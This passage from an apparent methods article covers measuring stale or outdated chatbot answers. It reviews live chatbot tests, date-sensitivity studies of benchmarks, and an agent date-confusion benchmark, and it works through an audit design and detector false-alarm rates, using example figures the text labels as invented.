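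### Tests of live chatbots

Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then annotated repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. The charity scores timeliness separately from consistency, which is useful because a chatbot that gives last year's figure every day is consistent but out of date. A chatbot that alternates between the old and new figures could pass or fail a one-day test depending on the day.

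Many of the answers were accurate. Besides the missed policy changes described earlier, Full Fact found a few clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often a chatbot is out of date, but asking them repeatedly can reveal errors that appear only some of the time.

A much larger test came before the US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers from seven AI products. The firm Dewey Digital collected them for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using the exact wording of popular Google searches as questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the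 wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

The 13.9% includes other factual errors as well as outdated answers. Gardner also gives no separate results for voting rules that hadn't changed, so the figures don't show how many of the errors come from rule changes.

The interface a tester uses can also affect the results. Organisers of an earlier election test, described in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, used developer interfaces and acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots. To measure the difference for a particular chatbot, a tester could put the same questions to both interfaces within the same hour, repeat this on several days and compare the answers question by question. Comparing only overall error rates could miss differences, since the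 interfaces could have similar rates but be wrong about different rules.

Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports a July 2026 test that put 50 questions to 15 assistants in German and English. Forty-four questions concerned facts that had recently changed, and the other six were controls about facts that had not. One control was Germany's broadcasting fee, which is still €18.36 a month although a widely discussed recommendation would have raised it to €18.94. This is a good control because a model that repeated recent news might give the higher figure.

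Of the assistants' 1,320 answers about the changed facts, 242 (18%) were outdated or wrong, as were none of the 195 answers about the controls. The published error rate of 16% is lower because it also counts the answers about the controls. ChatGPT's answer about the tax rate for restaurant meals also depended on the language, with the current rate given in German and the old one in English.

This first-person account on a search-marketing site appears to be the only report of the test, and its author calls the counts directional. The six control facts are also too few. Even if they were a random sample, getting all six right would be compatible with errors on up to 39% of such facts, and asking about the same six 195 times doesn't change this. The author credits search for the most current answers, but Copilot visibly searched the web and still had the most errors (52 in 100 answers).

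### A date that changes every day

The date in a hidden system prompt can change answers that have nothing to do with dates. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models through standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and translation, changing only the date in the system prompt to each day of 2024. Scores on a model's best and worst dates differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on coding and 14 on mathematics.

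The 14-point gap is between the best and worst of 366 dates, so two ordinary days would usually differ by much less. Nearly all the differences in mathematics scores are multiples of 1/132, which suggests a sample of 132 questions, where 14 points is about 19 answers. A date that raised one model's multiple-choice score above its yearly average was about as likely to lower another model's score as to raise it. Rewording the system prompt had an effect of similar size, so the models probably respond to small prompt changes in general. The date is unusual because it changes every day without anyone deciding to change it.

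Testers may not be able to see the date a model is given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left GPT-5.1's system prompt empty, but the provider's servers still supplied the date. Over one week in December 2025, the model's score on a set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4 points. Running each test twice on the same day gave identical scores, so the date is the most likely cause, although an unannounced change to the service could produce the same pattern.

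A model's overall accuracy can stay fairly steady while many of its individual answers change. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open models on four benchmarks. When they changed the date setting from one date to another between 2024 and 2026, a median of 6.6% of items switched between right and wrong, but accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. Changing the date by one day switched 4.3% of items. Repeated runs produced identical text when the date and all other settings were fixed, but none of the eleven evaluation packages they examined fixes the date by default.

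At a daily switch rate of 4.3%, about two answers on a 50-question test change each day, so a tester who sees two answers change overnight shouldn't conclude that the company has updated the model. If a language model scores the answers, its prompt needs a fixed date too, since Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date altered scoring models' verdicts.

A test for stale beliefs that uses a fixed date may misrepresent what users see, because the product gives the model today's date, and a date cue can lead the model to give a newer answer. An evaluator can measure the product's error rate by running it as users do, and compare model versions by fixing the date in the developer interface.

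### Agents that reason from an old date

Products with search can also pick up a wrong date while they work. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RT-QA, which tests agents on facts that can change daily, such as weather, prices and events. Each of its 320 Chinese questions comes with a program that fetches the current answer from a chosen website while the agent is answering. This largely avoids expired reference answers, but about 5% of the programs needed repair during the test because websites had changed.

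Eight models, all now old, answered the questions on six days in January 2026. The best averaged 46.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 30.1% to 41.6% in a single day, so a one-day test could have been very misleading. Zhou and colleagues attributed 45% of the errors to poor searching, such as relying on the search engine's short summaries without opening the page. Another 20% involved dates.

In one case, the agent had to find the city where an institute was founded in October 2025, then say which exhibitions were starting "this month" at that city's museum. The system prompt gave the current date, which was in January 2026. The agent correctly identified Shenzhen but then looked for exhibitions in October 2025, treating the founding date as the present.

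Zhou and colleagues argue that this error explains why seven of the eight models did worst on questions with one such intermediate step, and better on questions with two or more. To test the idea, they added an instruction to put the current date ahead of any retrieved one, and ran the questions again on 20 January:

| Intermediate steps | 10 January | 15 January | 20 January, with the instruction |
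|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33.0% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Two or more | 39.0% | 44.1% | 37.3% |

The paper concludes that the instruction fixed the problem, but accuracy on the one-step questions had been almost as high five days earlier without it. The one-step questions overtook the harder ones mainly because accuracy on the harder ones fell. In a separate test with Qwen3-235B, telling the model to distinguish retrieved dates from the current one raised accuracy from 28.2% to 30.6%, a small gain compared with that model's daily swings. The Shenzhen case shows that the error occurs, but these experiments don't establish how much it lowers accuracy. A better test would run the prompts with and without the instruction at the same time on the same questions.

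### A small audit

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot gives outdated answers about recent changes. They choose 100 facts that changed in the past year and pair each with a similar fact that didn't change, as a control. For example, they pair a country that has a new finance minister with one that kept the same minister. They ask all 200 questions once a day for five days, each time in a new conversation, and score the 1,000 answers as described earlier.

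These are invented results for the changed facts:

| Number of facts | Outdated answers out of five |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 80 | 0 |

The outdated-answer rate is (10 × 5 + 10 × 2) / 500, or 14%. A single day's test would probably give a similar rate but catch only about 14 of the 20 affected facts. The repeated runs also separate the ten facts whose answers are always outdated from the ten whose answers depend on the day. The evaluator can investigate the second group by comparing the searches and settings behind the different answers.

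The confidence interval has to reflect the number of facts, because five answers about one minister are not five independent pieces of evidence. The evaluator calculates each fact's own outdated-answer rate (1, 0.4 or 0 here) and uses the spread of those rates:

standard error = standard deviation of the facts' rates / √(number of facts)

The standard deviation is 0.31, so the standard error is 3.1 points and the 95% interval is about 8% to 20%. Treating all 500 answers as independent would give 11% to 17%, which is too narrow. If 4% of the answers about the controls are wrong, the evaluator also knows the chatbot is fairly reliable on facts of this kind that haven't changed.

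A month later, the evaluator repeats the test. Suppose the model now always gives current answers for six of the ten facts that had always drawn outdated ones, and nothing else has changed. The rate has fallen by 6 points, to 8%. Comparing each fact with its own earlier result gives an interval of roughly 1 to 11 points for the fall. If each test had used a different sample of 100 facts, the interval would run from a rise of about 1.5 points to a fall of 13.5, and the evaluator couldn't rule out that nothing had improved.

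A reasonable schedule would be:

| When | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Every day | Ten changed facts and ten controls |
| Every month | All 200 questions, for five days |
| 1, 7, 30 and 90 days after a new change | The changed fact and a matching control |
| After an announced update, or a shift in the daily answers that lasts several days | All 200 questions |

The daily questions give early warning of a problem, but one changed answer among twenty is not a concern by itself. The questions asked at fixed intervals after a change measure how long the product takes to reflect it. Before each round, someone has to check the reference answers and move any control question whose correct answer has changed into the other group. The evaluator should regularly add questions about recent changes, but report the original questions separately so that their results remain comparable over time.

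### When most alarms are false

An audit covers only the questions the evaluator chose. To monitor everything users ask, a company might use a detector that flags answers likely to be stale. Suppose 5% of answers are stale, and the detector flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. A detector with an AUROC in the high 0.80s, such as the drift probe described earlier, could plausibly have these rates.

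Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are stale and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 230 alarms are therefore right, or about 17%. In general:

share of alarms that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of answers that are stale, s the share of stale answers that the detector flags, and f the share of other answers that it flags. The same detector gives very different results as p changes:

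| Stale answers | Correct alarms per 1,000 answers | False alarms per 1,000 answers | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 14% | 112 | 172 | 39% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

When a developer tests the detector on equal numbers of stale and current answers, 80% of its alarms are right, but that share can be much lower after launch, when stale answers are rarer. The audit's 14% would also be too high a figure to use for p, because it applies only to recently changed facts. If one user question in ten concerns such a fact and the other answers are never stale, 1.4% of all answers are stale and about 5% of alarms are right.

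Whether the false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If it triggers a web search, the company pays for 230 searches to catch 40 of the 50 stale answers, which may be good value. If it shows users a warning, 190 of the 230 warnings will be wrong, and people may learn to ignore them.

The share of answers flagged is also a poor measure of how many are stale, since this detector would flag 20% of answers even if none were stale. When 5% are stale, it flags 23%. If the share flagged later rises to 26%, the share of stale answers may have doubled to 10%, or the detector may now be wrongly flagging 23% of the answers that aren't stale instead of 20%. A new model or a change in what users ask could cause either. The company can find out which happened by regularly checking random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers by hand.
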